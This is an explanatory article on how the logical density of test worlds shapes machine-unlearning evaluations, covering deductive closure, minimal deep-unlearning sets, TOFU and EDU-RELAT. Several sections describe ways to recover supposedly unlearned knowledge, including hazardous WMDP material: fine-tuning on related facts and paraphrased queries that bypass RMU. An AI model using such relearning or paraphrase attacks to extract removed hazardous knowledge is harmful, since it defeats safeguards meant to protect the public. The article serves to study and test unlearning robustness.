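# How the logical density of a test world shapes safety evaluation results

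## What makes a test world logically dense or sparse?

Researchers try out safety methods for AI systems in a test world, which is a set of facts, rules and situations that someone has invented, staged or taken from real text. The logical density of a test world is how far its facts follow from one another under its rules. Someone who loses one fact about a dense world can often work it out from the others, but usually can't in a sparse world, where few facts support any other.

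Density matters most obviously for machine unlearning, which alters a trained language model, without retraining it from scratch, so that it no longer gives out certain knowledge. Developers may want this for personal data that someone has asked them to erase, copyrighted text, or instructions for building weapons. They specify a forget set of facts to remove and a retain set of facts to keep. If the retained facts imply a forgotten one, the deletion may achieve little. Density may also affect lie detectors and tests of how AI agents behave, though less directly.

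This research uses four broad kinds of test world. A toy knowledge base is a list of invented facts, usually about made-up people, that researchers train into a model. A gridworld is a small simulated world of cells where an agent moves and acts under fixed rules. A staged scenario places a model in a written situation, such as a job at a fictitious company, to see what it does. Real corpora, such as Wikipedia or a series of novels, contain facts that nobody arranged for a test, and they have gaps and errors. A tester can list everything that is true in a toy knowledge base or a gridworld, but not in Wikipedia.

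"Logical density", which is not an established term, refers here to a property that papers discuss as entanglement, inter-connectivity or correlation. Those words also cover several other things, so an example with only three people is a useful place to start.

### One small family

The example comes from Wu, Yadav and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Deep Unlearning in Large Language Models*, who built a toy knowledge base called EDU-RELAT out of 400 family relationships and 300 biographical facts about 100 fictitious people. Camila Flores's husband is Xavier Ross. Wyatt Ross's father is also Xavier Ross. Each of these facts is a triple, made up of an object, a relation and a second object: (Camila, husband, Xavier) and (Wyatt, father, Xavier). A rule has conditions on its left and a conclusion on its right, with letters that any person can fill:

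(X, husband, Z) ∧ (Y, father, Z) → (X, child, Y)

The sign ∧ means "and". If X is Camila, Z is Xavier and Y is Wyatt, the two facts imply a third, (Camila, child, Wyatt), which means that Wyatt is Camila's child.

The deductive closure of a set of facts is everything that follows from it under the rules, including the original facts. We can find it by applying every rule to every combination of facts, adding the conclusions, and repeating until nothing new appears. If we start with the marriage and who Wyatt's father is, the first pass adds that Wyatt is Camila's child. The second pass adds nothing, so the closure has three facts.

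Suppose that (Camila, child, Wyatt) is the target, the fact that an unlearning method should remove. The marriage and the fact about Wyatt's father form a supporting path, a set of other facts that jointly imply the target. Removing either fact breaks the path. A cut is a set of facts whose removal breaks every supporting path to the target, so in this family the marriage alone is a cut, and so is the fact about Wyatt's father. A method that deletes only the target achieves little, because anyone who can extract the other two facts from the model can deduce the target from them. Wu and colleagues reserve the name "deep unlearning" for removal that prevents this.

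In real families the rule can fail. If Xavier had Wyatt with an earlier wife, Camila is Wyatt's stepmother, so both starting facts are true but the conclusion is false. Two other rules in the paper, read literally, imply that a person's son-in-law or daughter-in-law is also that person's child. These problems don't affect the calculations within EDU-RELAT, where the rules define what follows from what, but they make the results harder to apply to real people. A model trained on a lot of text about stepfamilies might correctly avoid an inference that the scoring treats as valid.

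### What "closed" can mean

People use the word "closed" in three senses when discussing test worlds, and a world can be closed in one sense but open in another.

The closed-world assumption is the convention that whatever is not stated or derivable is false. Under the open-world assumption, it is merely unknown. *On Closed World Data Bases* (Reiter, 1977) illustrates the closed-world assumption with an airline database. If no entry shows that Air Canada flight 103 connects Vancouver with Toulouse, the user concludes that it does not. Reiter's second example is a school with four teachers, a, b, c and d, where the records show that a and b teach a certain student. If a user asks which teachers do not teach that student, the closed-world answer is c and d, while the open-world answer is empty because the records do not rule out any teacher.

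The choice between the closed-world and open-world assumptions changes what it means to forget. If a tester deletes the marriage and the target fact from the small family, then asks whether Wyatt is Camila's child, the correct answer is "no" under the closed-world assumption and "unknown" under the open-world assumption. An unlearned model that answers "no" has arguably picked up a false belief, while one that answers "I don't know" is closer to never having learned the fact. A tester who counts both answers as successful forgetting misses this difference.

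The closed-world assumption can also produce contradictions. Suppose a database records only that Wyatt's father is either Xavier or another man. Neither possibility can be proved, so both are assumed false, which contradicts the record. Reiter proved that this cannot happen when a database consists only of plain facts and rules with a single positive conclusion, such as the family rule.

A set of facts is deductively closed if it already contains everything its rules can derive from it. The facts about the marriage and Wyatt's father do not form such a set until (Camila, child, Wyatt) is added. The definition does not cover facts outside the set, so a reader may still treat them as false or as unknown.

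In the remaining sense, a world is closed when the tester knows all its facts, as the inventor of a fictitious family does. This sense is easily confused with Reiter's convention, because the convention is only safe when such knowledge exists. Reiter pointed out that it presumes total knowledge of the domain, and the textbook section *Complete Knowledge Assumption* uses its title as another name for the closed-world assumption. But people can apply the convention to an incomplete database, and then they get wrong answers. Wu and colleagues looked for test material in real knowledge bases and found entries recording that country A is a neighbour of country B, with no entry for the reverse. That database is not deductively closed under the rule that neighbours are mutual, and its users do not have all the facts. Anyone who read it under the closed-world assumption, without adding the rule,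 would conclude that B does not border A.

### Four measures, and how they disagree

There are at least four ways to put a number on how connected a world is.

The most direct way to measure logical density is to count the supporting paths to a target. Each path should include only the stated facts required to support the target, so that irrelevant facts don't inflate the count. The small family has one path to (Camila, child, Wyatt).

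A second measure is the size of the smallest cut, the fewest other facts whose removal breaks every path. In the family this is also one. EDU-RELAT's scoring uses a related notion, the "minimal deep unlearning set", which also includes the target if it is a stored fact, so for this family the set contains two facts. "Minimal" here means that removing only part of the set would not be enough, though a different, smaller set may still exist. Unlearning some single facts in EDU-RELAT requires removing more than ten facts.

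The inferred-to-atomic ratio comes from research on how models learn to reason. *Grokked Transformers are Implicit Reasoners* (Wang, Yue and colleagues, 2024) defines it as the number of derived facts in the training data divided by the number of basic, or "atomic", facts. If the training text for the small family states all three facts, the ratio is one derived fact to two basic ones, or 0.5. If the text leaves out the derived fact, Wyatt's relation to Camila, the ratio is zero, although that fact still follows from the other two. The ratio therefore depends on which facts the training text states as well as on the world it describes.

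Abramov, Steinbauer and Kasneci (2025), in *Grokking in the Wild*, computed the ratio separately for each relation. In their example, Obama's wife is Michelle, Michelle was born in 1964, and *Mary Poppins* came out in 1964. These three basic facts chain into two two-step facts, such as the birth year of Obama's wife, for a ratio of about 0.67. Two synthetic additions to the graph raise the ratio to 1.2. These figures count only two-step chains. Including the three-step chain from Obama to *Mary Poppins* would raise the starting ratio from 0.67 to 1, so a ratio means little unless we know which chain lengths it counts. For 2WikiMultiHopQA, a set of questions based on Wikipedia, Abramov and colleagues put the ratio at about 0.5, the same as for Camila's family.

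They also derived a limit on the ratio of two-step facts to basic facts. In a large graph with randomly placed links and an average of b basic facts per entity, each basic fact leads to about b two-step facts. The random graph in Wang and colleagues' experiments gives every entity 20 facts, so high ratios are easy to reach. Real knowledge graphs usually have far fewer facts per entity.

Ordinary graph density is the share of possible pairs of entities that are linked by a stated relationship. It ignores rules. With n entities and m linked pairs, the density is 2m / (n(n − 1)). The family has three people and two linked pairs, so its density is 4/6, or about 0.67.

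Small changes to the family make these numbers diverge. The table below starts from the two original facts and makes one change at a time. It allows two extra rules: if A is B's mother, then B is A's child, and a husband's child is also his wife's child. It also assumes that the training text states every derived fact.

| Version of the family | Supporting paths to the target | Smallest cut | Inferred-to-atomic ratio | Graph density |
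|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original: Camila's husband is Xavier, Wyatt's father is Xavier | 1 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.67 |
| Original, plus "Wyatt's mother is Camila" | 2 | 2 | 0.33 | 1.00 |
| Original, plus "Xavier's child is Wyatt" | 2 | 1 | 0.33 | 0.67 |
| Original, plus "Wyatt's employer is Camila" | 1 | 1 | 0.33 | 1.00 |
| Original, plus two more children whose father is Xavier | 1 | 1 | 0.75 | 0.40 |

Naming Wyatt's mother makes the target harder to remove, because a method must now delete that fact and also break the older path. The inferred-to-atomic ratio falls, because the family has gained a basic fact and no new conclusion. Stating that Xavier's child is Wyatt adds a second path but doesn't enlarge the smallest cut, because both paths run through the marriage. A method could also keep the marriage and delete both facts that connect Xavier with Wyatt. That cut is minimal in the weaker sense,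 since it has two members where one would have been enough. The employer fact raises graph density to its maximum but implies nothing about anyone's parents. The extra children lower graph density, but they raise the ratio because each new father fact brings a new conclusion about Camila.

For unlearning, the smallest cut is probably the most informative of these numbers, since it is the fewest other facts a method must remove along with the target. Graph density is the easiest to compute but the least informative. Qiu, Shen and colleagues (2024), in *How Data Inter-connectivity Shapes LLMs Unlearning*, built three groups of ten fictitious companies linked by 9, 21 and 45 sales contracts, giving graph densities of 0.20, 0.47 and 1.00. But they generated the contract terms at random, so knowing when one company signed with a second does not reveal when it signed with a third, however many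 contracts there are. The experiment varies how often each company appears and with whom, but barely changes which facts can be deduced from others.

Calling one test world denser than another requires a formula for density. *What the "Spotless" Mind Remembers* (Shah, Hu and Le, 2025) compares a graph of the Harry Potter books, with 1,296 entities and 35,922 links, to one of US senators, with 1,550 entities and 53,835 links, and describes the senators' graph as denser. The senators' graph has more links per entity, about 35 against 28, but by the ordinary formula the two densities are nearly the same, at 0.045 and 0.043.

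### Implied, mentioned together, or in the same passage

Studies disagree over the numbers because they disagree over what counts as a connection. A connection may mean that one fact implies another, that two entities appear together in a text, or that two facts appear in the same passage. Studies often treat these as the same thing.

Only implication bears directly on logical density, and outside toy worlds the implying facts often support a conclusion without guaranteeing it. In *Do LLMs Really Forget?*, Wei, Niu and colleagues (2025) illustrated "knowledge correlation" with a model that forgets that Mount Fuji is a volcano but still knows that it has a summit crater and that volcanic activity forms craters. Those facts are good evidence that Fuji is a volcano, but not proof, because meteorites also make craters. Wei and colleagues also inferred that Paris is the capital of France because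 the Élysée Palace, a seat of French government, is there. The same reasoning would fail in the Netherlands, where the government sits in The Hague but the capital is Amsterdam. Wei and colleagues therefore scored how strongly the surrounding facts support a target, whereas EDU-RELAT gives a yes or a no.

How strictly facts imply one another depends a good deal on the relations involved. The benchmark *GONE (2026)* takes facts from two real knowledge graphs, Wikidata and ConceptNet. In Wikidata, a relation such as "capital of" has a single correct answer when reversed, so chains of facts lead to a definite answer. ConceptNet records associations, such as what an object is used for, and chains of those are unreliable. *GONE* applies its strict tests of multi-step leakage only to the Wikidata facts.

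Appearing in the same text is a much weaker tie. Shah and colleagues linked Harry Potter characters, places and objects that occur in the same chapters, and senators and others who occur together in Wikipedia articles. Even if Camila and Wyatt appeared together in a hundred chapters, it would not follow that they are related. A text can also imply a fact that co-occurrence does not reveal. Zhang, Li and Wu (2024) showed this in *Co-occurrence is not Factual Association in Language Models* with a short passage that assigns red to London, green to Paris and blue to Rome, then says that the colour of the capital of France is green. The passage implies that the capital is Paris, even though all three cities occur with France equally often.

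This distinction affects what models learn. Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3 8B, an openly available language model, on invented facts about countries, cities and animals. When trained on direct statements, the model answered every simple question correctly but only 38.8% of questions that required combining two facts. When trained on indirect passages like the one about colours, it again answered every simple question correctly, along with 92.5% of the two-fact questions. The direct statements often mentioned the same things together, which taught the model to repeat an answer but gave it little it could reason with.

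Facts can share a passage without being logically connected. *Learning-Time Encoding Shapes Unlearning in LLMs* (Wu, Garov and Chaudhuri, 2025), a later study by some of the EDU-RELAT researchers, calls facts entangled when a fact to forget and a fact to keep appear in the same chunk of training text. One of its passages gives Richard Perry's birth in Maryland in 1956, his work as an airline pilot, his marriage and the names of his four children. His job does not imply his birth year. Splitting the passage into separate sentences, or merging them again, leaves the facts and their supporting paths unchanged, so any resulting change in unlearning must come from the text.

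"Entanglement" is also used in senses unrelated to how facts imply one another. In *TOFU (2024)*, a widely used unlearning benchmark about fictitious authors, "knowledge entanglement" means that when the model forgets one thing, it unexpectedly loses others. This can happen even when no fact in the test implies any other. *What makes unlearning hard and what to do about it (2024)* measures entanglement as the overlap between the forget set and the retain set in embedding space, the numerical space in which a model represents its inputs.

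This last kind needs a separate name because entanglement in this sense is a property of the model, and it can change while the test world stays the same. In *Entangled Representations Amplify Collateral Damage in Unlearning*, Wybitul, Rudner and Schroeder de Witt (2026) trained six small language models on English Wikipedia. They varied the training procedure so that knowledge of biology was more or less entangled with other knowledge, meaning that the two shared more or less internal structure. They then made each model forget biology. For the same amount of forgetting, the least entangled models suffered about four times less damage to other knowledge than the most entangled one under two unlearning methods, and about 1.3 times less under a third, where the results overlapped within their margins of error. All six models had trained on the same articles, which contained the same facts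 and implications.

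## What can a test with unconnected facts show about unlearning?

Researchers judge unlearning by two standards. The first requires the model to behave as if it had never been trained on the forgotten fact. The second, called deep unlearning, requires that the fact can't be derived from the facts the model retains. The two standards agree when the facts in a test world are unconnected, but they can conflict when many of the facts are logically connected.

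Suppose that a developer wants to remove from a model the fact that Wyatt is Camila's child. In a sparse version of the family, the training text contains nothing about Camila's marriage or Wyatt's father. The target fact can't be deduced from the remaining text, so a model retrained from scratch without it meets both standards. In the dense version, the text also states that Xavier is Camila's husband and Wyatt's father. A model retrained without the target meets the first standard by definition but fails the second, because it still learns those two facts, which form the supporting path that Wu and colleagues described. A method that also removed the marriage would meet the second standard but fail the first, since the retrained model retains that fact.

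The developer could reconcile the standards by adding the marriage to the forget set, but would then have to decide which facts belong there. *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (Bogen, Cooper and colleagues, 2024) argues that such decisions are difficult and sometimes arbitrary. It distinguishes removal, which eliminates the influence of particular training data, from suppression, which makes certain outputs less likely. It notes that retraining, which researchers often call the "gold standard" of unlearning, achieves removal but doesn't guarantee suppression. A model retrained without any copyrighted picture of Spiderman might still draw him, perhaps because it learned from photographs of people in Halloween costumes. Removing everything about spiders, comic books and the colours red and blue might prevent this, but would destroy a lot of unrelated knowledge.

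The same problem arises without strict rules of deduction. In another of their examples, a developer retrains a model without one person's records but keeps those of similar people. A user who gives the model the person's address and demographic details may then get an accurate statement about that person's health.

The appropriate standard depends on the purpose. Bogen and colleagues note that a request to erase personal data under European privacy law might not concern a model's outputs at all. For weapons instructions, the second standard seems more relevant, since a model that can reconstruct them is dangerous whatever its training data contained.

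Methods that need less computation than retraining can't always meet even the first standard. Many of them use only the trained model and the forget set. Radić, Singhal and Sanyal (2026), in *Why Forget-Only Unlearning Needs Memorization*, showed that these methods can't always match retraining, because different datasets can produce the same model but require different results after the same deletion. For example, a simple program that separates small numbers from large ones may store only the example at the boundary. If someone deletes that example, the new boundary depends on the next-nearest one, which the program has not kept. *On the Impossibility of Retrain Equivalence in Machine Unlearning* (2025) finds a related limit. When a model learns in several stages, a method that uses only the forget set and has no record of those stages cannot in general match a retrained model. Neither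 limit requires facts to imply one another, so both apply in sparse worlds too.

### TOFU and its reference model

*TOFU* measures unlearning by the first standard, and *Grokked Models are Better Unlearners* (2025) calls it the "de facto testbed" for language models. It has 20 question-and-answer pairs about each of 200 fictitious authors. OpenAI's GPT-4 wrote the pairs from attributes that the researchers supplied, such as birthplace, birth year, genre and the parents' jobs. When an earlier version left these attributes to GPT-4, most of the authors were born between 1970 and 1980, and many of their books had "echoes" or "shadows" in the title.

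The researchers fine-tune a model on all 4,000 answers, then apply an unlearning method to remove 2, 10 or 20 whole authors (the forget set). They also fine-tune a fresh copy of the original model on only the remaining authors. This reference model shows how a model behaves if it has never seen the forget set. Making it takes little compute because the authors appear only in the fine-tuning data, not in the far larger body of text that the model learned from first.

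For each question about a forgotten author, the researchers calculate a truth ratio:

truth ratio = average probability of several wrong answers / probability of a reworded correct answer

The probabilities are adjusted for answer length. A model that knows the answer should have a low ratio. A statistical test then compares the distribution of ratios in the unlearned model with that in the reference model, and unlearning counts as successful if the test finds no significant difference. With two authors to forget, none of the four methods in *TOFU* passed at the usual 5% threshold. With more authors, the methods that came close to the reference model made the models unusable. A model that produces gibberish can pass the test because it gives right and wrong answers similarly low probabilities, so *TOFU* scores usefulness separately.

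TOFU has few connections between facts about different authors, but more between facts about the same author. Qiu and colleagues found only weak links between authors, such as a shared country of birth. They compared unlearning the nine American authors with unlearning authors who are the only ones from their country. Their score combines failure to forget with damage to other knowledge, and zero is ideal. The American authors scored only about 2 to 5 points worse, on scores that ranged from about 22 to 73.

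In *TOFU*, the facts about each author are "tightly coupled" around the author's identity, as *C²U in RAG* (2026) puts it. One question gives the date and place of Basil Mahfouz Al-Kuwaiti's birth and asks for his name, while another gives his name and asks where he was born. Anyone who knows the answer to the second has a good clue to the first. These links hardly affect the scores, because the benchmark removes all the facts about an author together, leaving few retained facts that could help someone infer the forgotten ones. If a method had to remove a single answer, the other 19 about that author might reveal it, but *TOFU* leaves that task to future work. *Making LLMs Truly Forget* (2026) criticises the benchmark for overlooking whether related knowledge can be used to reconstruct a target.

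Facts with no logical connection can still be guessable. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable and Robust LLM Unlearning by Correcting Responses with Retrieved Exclusions*, questioned a reference model about authors it had never seen. They had GPT-4o judge the answers and told it to ignore anything a model could reasonably guess from the question. It still marked 23.75% of the answers as revealing the forgotten information, compared with 98.25% for a model trained on every author. For example, the reference model correctly answered that Aysha Al-Hashim had occasionally written historical fiction. Kim and colleagues suggest that the retained authors resemble the forgotten ones closely enough to make some answers predictable.

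Under the first standard, the right leakage rate for these questions is about 24%, not zero. Gradient difference, which trains a model away from the forgotten answers while reinforcing the retained ones, lowered the rate to zero, but it produced replies that the reference model would almost never give. RMU, which disrupts a model's internal activity when forgotten topics come up, leaked only 4% of answers to direct questions. But when Kim and colleagues described the authors in general terms instead of naming them, RMU leaked 14.55%, close to the fully trained model's 15.6% and well above the reference model's 3.6%. RMU had apparently blocked answers to direct questions without removing much of the information.

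### Relearning some facts to test for others

Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, devised a test to distinguish removed information from hidden information. It has four steps:

1. Collect facts that the model knows, choosing them so that none helps anyone guess another.
2. Apply an unlearning method to all of them.
3. Split the facts at random into two groups, and fine-tune the unlearned model on the first group.
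4. Ask the model about the second group, which the fine-tuning left out.

If the model can now answer questions about the second group, the information must still have been in its weights (the numbers that training adjusts), because the first group could not have supplied it.

Deeb and Roger define complete removal as I(U(θ); Y) = 0. Here θ is the trained weights, U is the unlearning method, Y is the correct answer, and I is mutual information, which measures how much can be learned about one variable from another. For example, the World Health Organization was founded in 1948, but if the true year had been 1949, the weights after successful unlearning should not be predictably different.

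The small family shows why the test needs independent facts. Suppose the first group contains Camila's marriage and the identity of Wyatt's father, and the second contains the fact that Wyatt is Camila's child. If the model identified Wyatt as Camila's child after fine-tuning on the first group, a tester couldn't tell whether it had kept that fact or deduced it from the restored ones. Independence also limits what a pass can show, because a method can remove every trace of a target without achieving deep unlearning.

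Deeb and Roger used four sets of multiple-choice questions. The first covers the years of 20th-century events. The second comes from MMLU, a broad exam-style benchmark. They sorted its subjects into ten categories so that the two groups of questions had no category in common. The third comes from WMDP, a benchmark of hazardous knowledge. They cut its biology and cybersecurity questions from 3,260 to 785 to remove those that relied on the same facts or skills. The fourth, Random Birthdays, pairs invented names with random birth years, so its facts are independent. To check this, they took a model that had never seen the birthdays and fine-tuned it on the first group. Its accuracy on the second group reached at most 31.2%, not far above the 25% expected from guessing.

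They then tested gradient difference, RMU and training on random wrong answers, mainly on Llama 3 8B. They reported a recovery rate, which is the unlearned model's accuracy on the second group after fine-tuning, divided by the original model's accuracy after the same fine-tuning. The recovery rate was at least 88% for every method on the three sets of facts that the model had learned in pretraining (its initial training on a huge body of text). On Random Birthdays, it stayed high for RMU but was below 35% for the other two methods. A rate below 35% is close to complete removal, since guessing alone would give at least 25%.

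The independence of the birthdays may not explain this better result, because the birthdays were also the only facts that the model had learned by fine-tuning. Deeb and Roger suspect that fine-tuning makes superficial changes that are easy to reverse. They warn that tests on fine-tuned facts may make unlearning look more robust than it is. The same concern applies to TOFU.

The test can find hidden birthdays, so a general failure to detect them doesn't seem to explain the low recovery rate. In a separate experiment, Deeb and Roger stored birthdays in the first half of a model's layers, then ran unlearning only on the second half, so the birthdays had to remain there. Accuracy on the birthdays targeted for unlearning fell to 35%, but fine-tuning on some of them quickly brought accuracy on the rest back to 83%. The test could still miss facts if an unlearning method hid each one in a different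 part of the model.

Small departures from independence can change the result. Random Birthdays originally contained a few duplicate names with different birthdays, and the test recovered the forgotten information in that version. After a reviewer asked about duplicates, Deeb and Roger replaced them, and most of the recovery disappeared for two of the three methods. Roger's blog post, *The case for unlearning that removes information from LLM weights*, still gives the older conclusion that no method came close to halving accuracy on any dataset.

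A commenter on that post objected that the test may be too strict. Even if someone perfectly removed everything about Harry Potter, the model might be left with a Potter-shaped hole, and a little fine-tuning could let it fill in the rest. Roger replied that an attacker might exploit such a hole too. The objection matters little for random birthdays, since knowing one doesn't help predict another. It matters more in a dense world, where a few recovered facts can narrow down many others.

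### Unconnected facts can share wording and weights

Fine-tuning on one fact can revive another even when neither is evidence for the other. Yoon, Hong and colleagues (2026) showed this with TOFU in *Rethinking Benign Relearning*. They made a model forget ten authors, then tried to revive the authors' full names with two kinds of fine-tuning data. The first kind contained other questions about the same authors, such as where Basil Mahfouz Al-Kuwaiti was born. The second contained questions about the full names of different authors, worded much like the forgotten questions.

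Training on questions about different authors consistently revived more of the forgotten names than training on data that contained those names. After 50 steps of unlearning with gradient ascent, which reverses training on the forget set, the data containing the names revived none of them, while the questions about different authors revived them after a few updates. This is striking because the data containing the names would help a human reader work out the answers. Yoon and colleagues attribute the difference to sentence structure. But the questions about different authors also share a task with the forgotten questions, naming an author from a description, so wording may not be the whole explanation.

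Kodama, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Empirical Unlearning with Combinatorial Interpretability*, studied the same effect in networks small enough to inspect directly. They trained two-layer networks to recognise when logical formulas such as this one are true:

(x₁ ∧ x₂ ∧ x₃ ∧ x₄) ∨ (x₅ ∧ x₆ ∧ x₇ ∧ x₈)

The sign ∨ means "or", and each variable is either true or false. Each bracketed expression is a clause, which represents one piece of knowledge. The two clauses share no variables, so neither implies the other.

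Kodama and colleagues erased a target clause in three ways: gradient ascent, a task vector and distillation. For the task vector, they trained a copy of the network further on the target and subtracted the resulting change in weights from the original network. For distillation, they trained a new network from random weights to imitate the old one on non-target data only, which makes this method the closest of the three to retraining. They then fine-tuned each network on the other clauses alone. They counted a clause as revived if, within 60 rounds of fine-tuning (called steps in the paper's text and epochs in its tables), the network recognised at least 80% of the cases that satisfied it.

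| Method | Runs that revived the clause, separate variables | Runs that revived the clause, shared variables | Distance from original weights, separate variables |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 46% | 83% | 0.000 |
| Task vector | 83% | 100% | 0.004 |
| Distillation | 0% | 6% | 1.013 |

The distances are for the weights of the neurons that detect clauses. Zero means the weights point in the same direction as before, and one means they are unrelated. Gradient ascent and the task vector stopped the networks from recognising the target while barely moving these weights.

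Kodama and colleagues also measured how much of the later movement ran along the line of the original erasure. For the task vector, fine-tuning on unrelated clauses gave an average share of at least 96%. Random movement would give about 30% to 40% for clauses of this size, so the fine-tuning seems to have largely undone the erasure. Logically independent facts can therefore share weights, and training on one can restore another without deduction.

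Revival was more common when clauses shared variables, but this doesn't measure the effect of logical density, because two clauses that share a variable still don't imply each other. Kodama and colleagues also chose their erasure settings using formulas with separate variables, and those settings may not have suited formulas with shared variables as well.

The distillation results also don't prove that nothing remained. The distilled networks failed to relearn the target within the limit even when the fine-tuning data included it alongside the other clauses, so they may have been slow to change. They did relearn it when trained on the target alone, taking a median of 17 rounds with separate variables, compared with 7 for networks unlearned by gradient ascent.

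## What must be removed when other facts imply the target?

Wu and colleagues use the deductive closure to define deep unlearning formally. Let K be the facts that a model knows before unlearning, R the rules, and U the facts that a method removes. Then K \ U is the set of facts that remain, and Ω(K \ U, R) is everything that follows from them. The method deeply unlearns a target fact t if

t ∉ Ω(K \ U, R)

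where ∉ means "is not in". If the method removes t but t still follows from the remaining facts, the unlearning is superficial.

A method could meet this definition by deleting everything the model knows, so Wu and colleagues score methods against minimal deep unlearning sets, which contain no unnecessary deletions.

A slightly larger version of the small family shows how these sets can differ. Suppose the model knows four facts: Camila's husband is Xavier, Xavier's wife is Camila, Wyatt's father is Xavier, and Wyatt is Camila's child. The last is the target. Suppose also that marriage is mutual under the rules, so each statement about the marriage implies the other. There are two minimal sets:

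- the target and the fact about Wyatt's father
- the target and both statements about the marriage

Removing the target and "Camila's husband is Xavier" would not be enough, because "Xavier's wife is Camila" implies that Xavier is Camila's husband. This second set of three deletions is larger than the first, but it is still minimal because a method that breaks the marriage link needs all three.

The definition of deep unlearning concerns what someone could deduce from the facts a model still gives out, whether or not the model makes the deduction itself. It also depends on the tester's rules. If the tester left out the rule that marriage is mutual, removing the target and one statement about the marriage would count as deep unlearning, although any human reader could still work out the answer.

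### Scoring partial removal

Wu and colleagues score a method on recall and accuracy. Recall is the share of a minimal set that the method removed. Since a target can have several minimal sets, they use the one that gives the highest score:

recall = the largest value of |U ∩ M| / |M| over all minimal sets M

Here |M| is the number of facts in M, and U ∩ M contains the facts in both U and M.

Accuracy is the share of other facts that the model still knows. If M* is the minimal set that gave the highest recall, then

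accuracy = |(K \ M*) \ U| / |K \ M*|

A method that removes exactly one minimal set scores 1 on both measures.

For example, adding six unrelated facts about people's jobs and birthplaces to the family brings the total to ten. A method then removes three facts: the target, "Camila's husband is Xavier", and one of the unrelated facts. It has removed one of the two facts in the smaller minimal set and two of the three in the larger one, so its recall is the higher fraction, 2/3, or about 0.67. The model retains six of the seven facts outside the larger set, so its accuracy is 6/7, or about 0.86. But the target still follows from "Xavier's wife is Camila" and the fact about Wyatt's father.

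Recall is exactly 1 when a method achieves deep unlearning, because any set of deletions that blocks the target must contain a minimal set. At any lower value, the target still follows from the remaining facts. The results below count a recall of 0.8 or more as success, so a method can succeed while the target is still deducible. If a minimal set has four facts or fewer, a method must remove all of them to reach 0.8, since three out of four is only 0.75. But if every minimal set has ten facts, removing eight facts from one of them is enough.

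### Finding the minimal sets

To calculate recall exactly, a tester must find the minimal set that best matches what the method removed. Wu and colleagues note that this can be NP-hard, which means no known algorithm solves every large case in reasonable time.

For example, a method that removes only the target has removed one fact from every minimal set, so its recall is 1 divided by the size of the smallest set. Calculating its recall therefore requires finding the fewest facts whose removal breaks every supporting path. This is the hitting set problem, which involves finding the smallest collection of items that includes at least one from each of many lists. Here, each list is a supporting path. The problem is NP-hard even if every list has only two items.

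The difficulty comes from overlapping paths. Ten separate two-fact paths have 2¹⁰ = 1,024 minimal cuts, because a method can delete either fact from each path. But these choices don't affect one another, and every cut has ten facts. When paths share facts, a deletion that breaks one path may also break others, so a tester might have to compare a huge number of combinations.

Wu and colleagues therefore use a random search to find some of the minimal sets:

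1. Start a removal list that contains only the target.
2. Take a fact from the list and find every combination of facts that implies it under one of the rules.
3. For each combination that has no fact on the list yet, choose one of its facts at random and add it.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 for every newly added fact. Then drop any facts that follow from K but are not in K itself.
5. Go through the list in random order, and restore any fact that the model can keep without making the target deducible.
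6. Run the whole search again with new random choices, to collect different minimal sets.

In the family, the third step of the search adds either the fact about Wyatt's father or "Camila's husband is Xavier" to the list. Nothing implies the fact about the father, so adding it completes the list. If the search adds the marriage instead, it must also add "Xavier's wife is Camila", which implies the marriage.

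The fifth step restores facts that did not need to be removed. Suppose two paths support the target, one through the marriage and the fact about Wyatt's father, and the other through the marriage and the fact that Xavier's child is Wyatt. The search might remove the fact about the father to break the first path, then remove the marriage to break the second. Removing the marriage breaks both paths, so the search can restore the fact about the father.

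Every set this search returns is minimal, but it may not return every minimal set. It found between 6 and 17 sets for more than half of the facts in EDU-RELAT. Wu and colleagues treat this as evidence that the approximation is good, but it doesn't show how many sets the search missed. If the search missed the set that best matches a method's deletions, the reported recall is too low.

### The number and shape of the paths

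Deep unlearning gets harder as the number of supporting paths grows. Suppose a method removes each supporting fact with probability 0.5, independently of the others. A two-fact path survives only if both facts survive, which has probability 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, so the method breaks the path with probability 0.75. If n such paths share no facts, the method breaks them all with probability 0.75ⁿ, which is 75% for one path and about 6% for ten.

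Now suppose that all ten paths share a fact, such as Camila's marriage. Half of the time, the method removes the shared fact, which breaks every path. Otherwise, it succeeds only if it removes the other fact in each of the ten paths, which has a probability of 1 in 1,024. Its overall chance of success is about 50%.

| Number of paths | Two facts each, none shared | Two facts each, one shared by all | Three facts each, none shared |
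|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75% | 75% | 88% |
| 2 | 56% | 63% | 77% |
| 5 | 24% | 52% | 51% |
| 10 | 6% | 50% | 26% |

The shape of the connections matters as well as their number. Random deletions are more likely to break a long path, because losing any one of its facts breaks it. Shape matters even more for a method that chooses its deletions carefully. To break ten two-fact paths, such a method must remove 10 of the 20 supporting facts if the paths are separate, but only 1 of 11 if they all share a fact.

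The same example shows how generous a recall threshold of 0.8 can be. With ten separate paths, every minimal set has eleven facts: the target and one fact from each path. Suppose the method always removes the target, and removes each supporting fact with probability 0.5. It breaks 7.5 paths on average, so its average recall is 8.5/11, or 0.77. It reaches a recall of 0.8 about 53% of the time but achieves deep unlearning only 6% of the time.

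Real methods don't remove facts independently. If related facts tend to disappear together, a method is more likely to break every path. In the extreme case, where the supporting facts either all survive or all disappear, the chance of success is 50% however many paths there are. So the percentages in the table are not predictions for any particular method.

### Four methods on fictitious families

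EDU-RELAT's 100 fictitious people span four generations, and 48 rules connect their family relationships. Wu and colleagues chose five facts for each of 11 relationships, such as "child" or "aunt", for a total of 55 targets. They fine-tuned GPT2-XL, Phi-1.5, Llama 2 7B and Llama 3 8B on questions like "Who is Richard Perry to Reid Perry?" until the models had memorised the answers. They then tried to make the models unlearn one target at a time. All four models are small and old by the standards of 2026.

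Two of the four unlearning methods were gradient ascent and the task vector, which Kodama and colleagues also used. The third, negative preference optimization (NPO), makes the target answer less likely while limiting how much the model changes. The fourth, Who's Harry Potter, trains a copy of the model further on the target, then lowers the probability of words that the copy favours more than the original does.

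Each method has a setting that controls how strongly it unlearns. For each target, Wu and colleagues tried several settings and recorded the model's accuracy when recall was at least 0.8. The table gives the averages from the 2024 version of their paper.

| Model | Gradient ascent | NPO | Task vector | Who's Harry Potter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT2-XL | 0.66 | 0.53 | 0.56 | 0.13 |
| Phi-1.5 | 0.62 | 0.41 | 0.56 | 0.21 |
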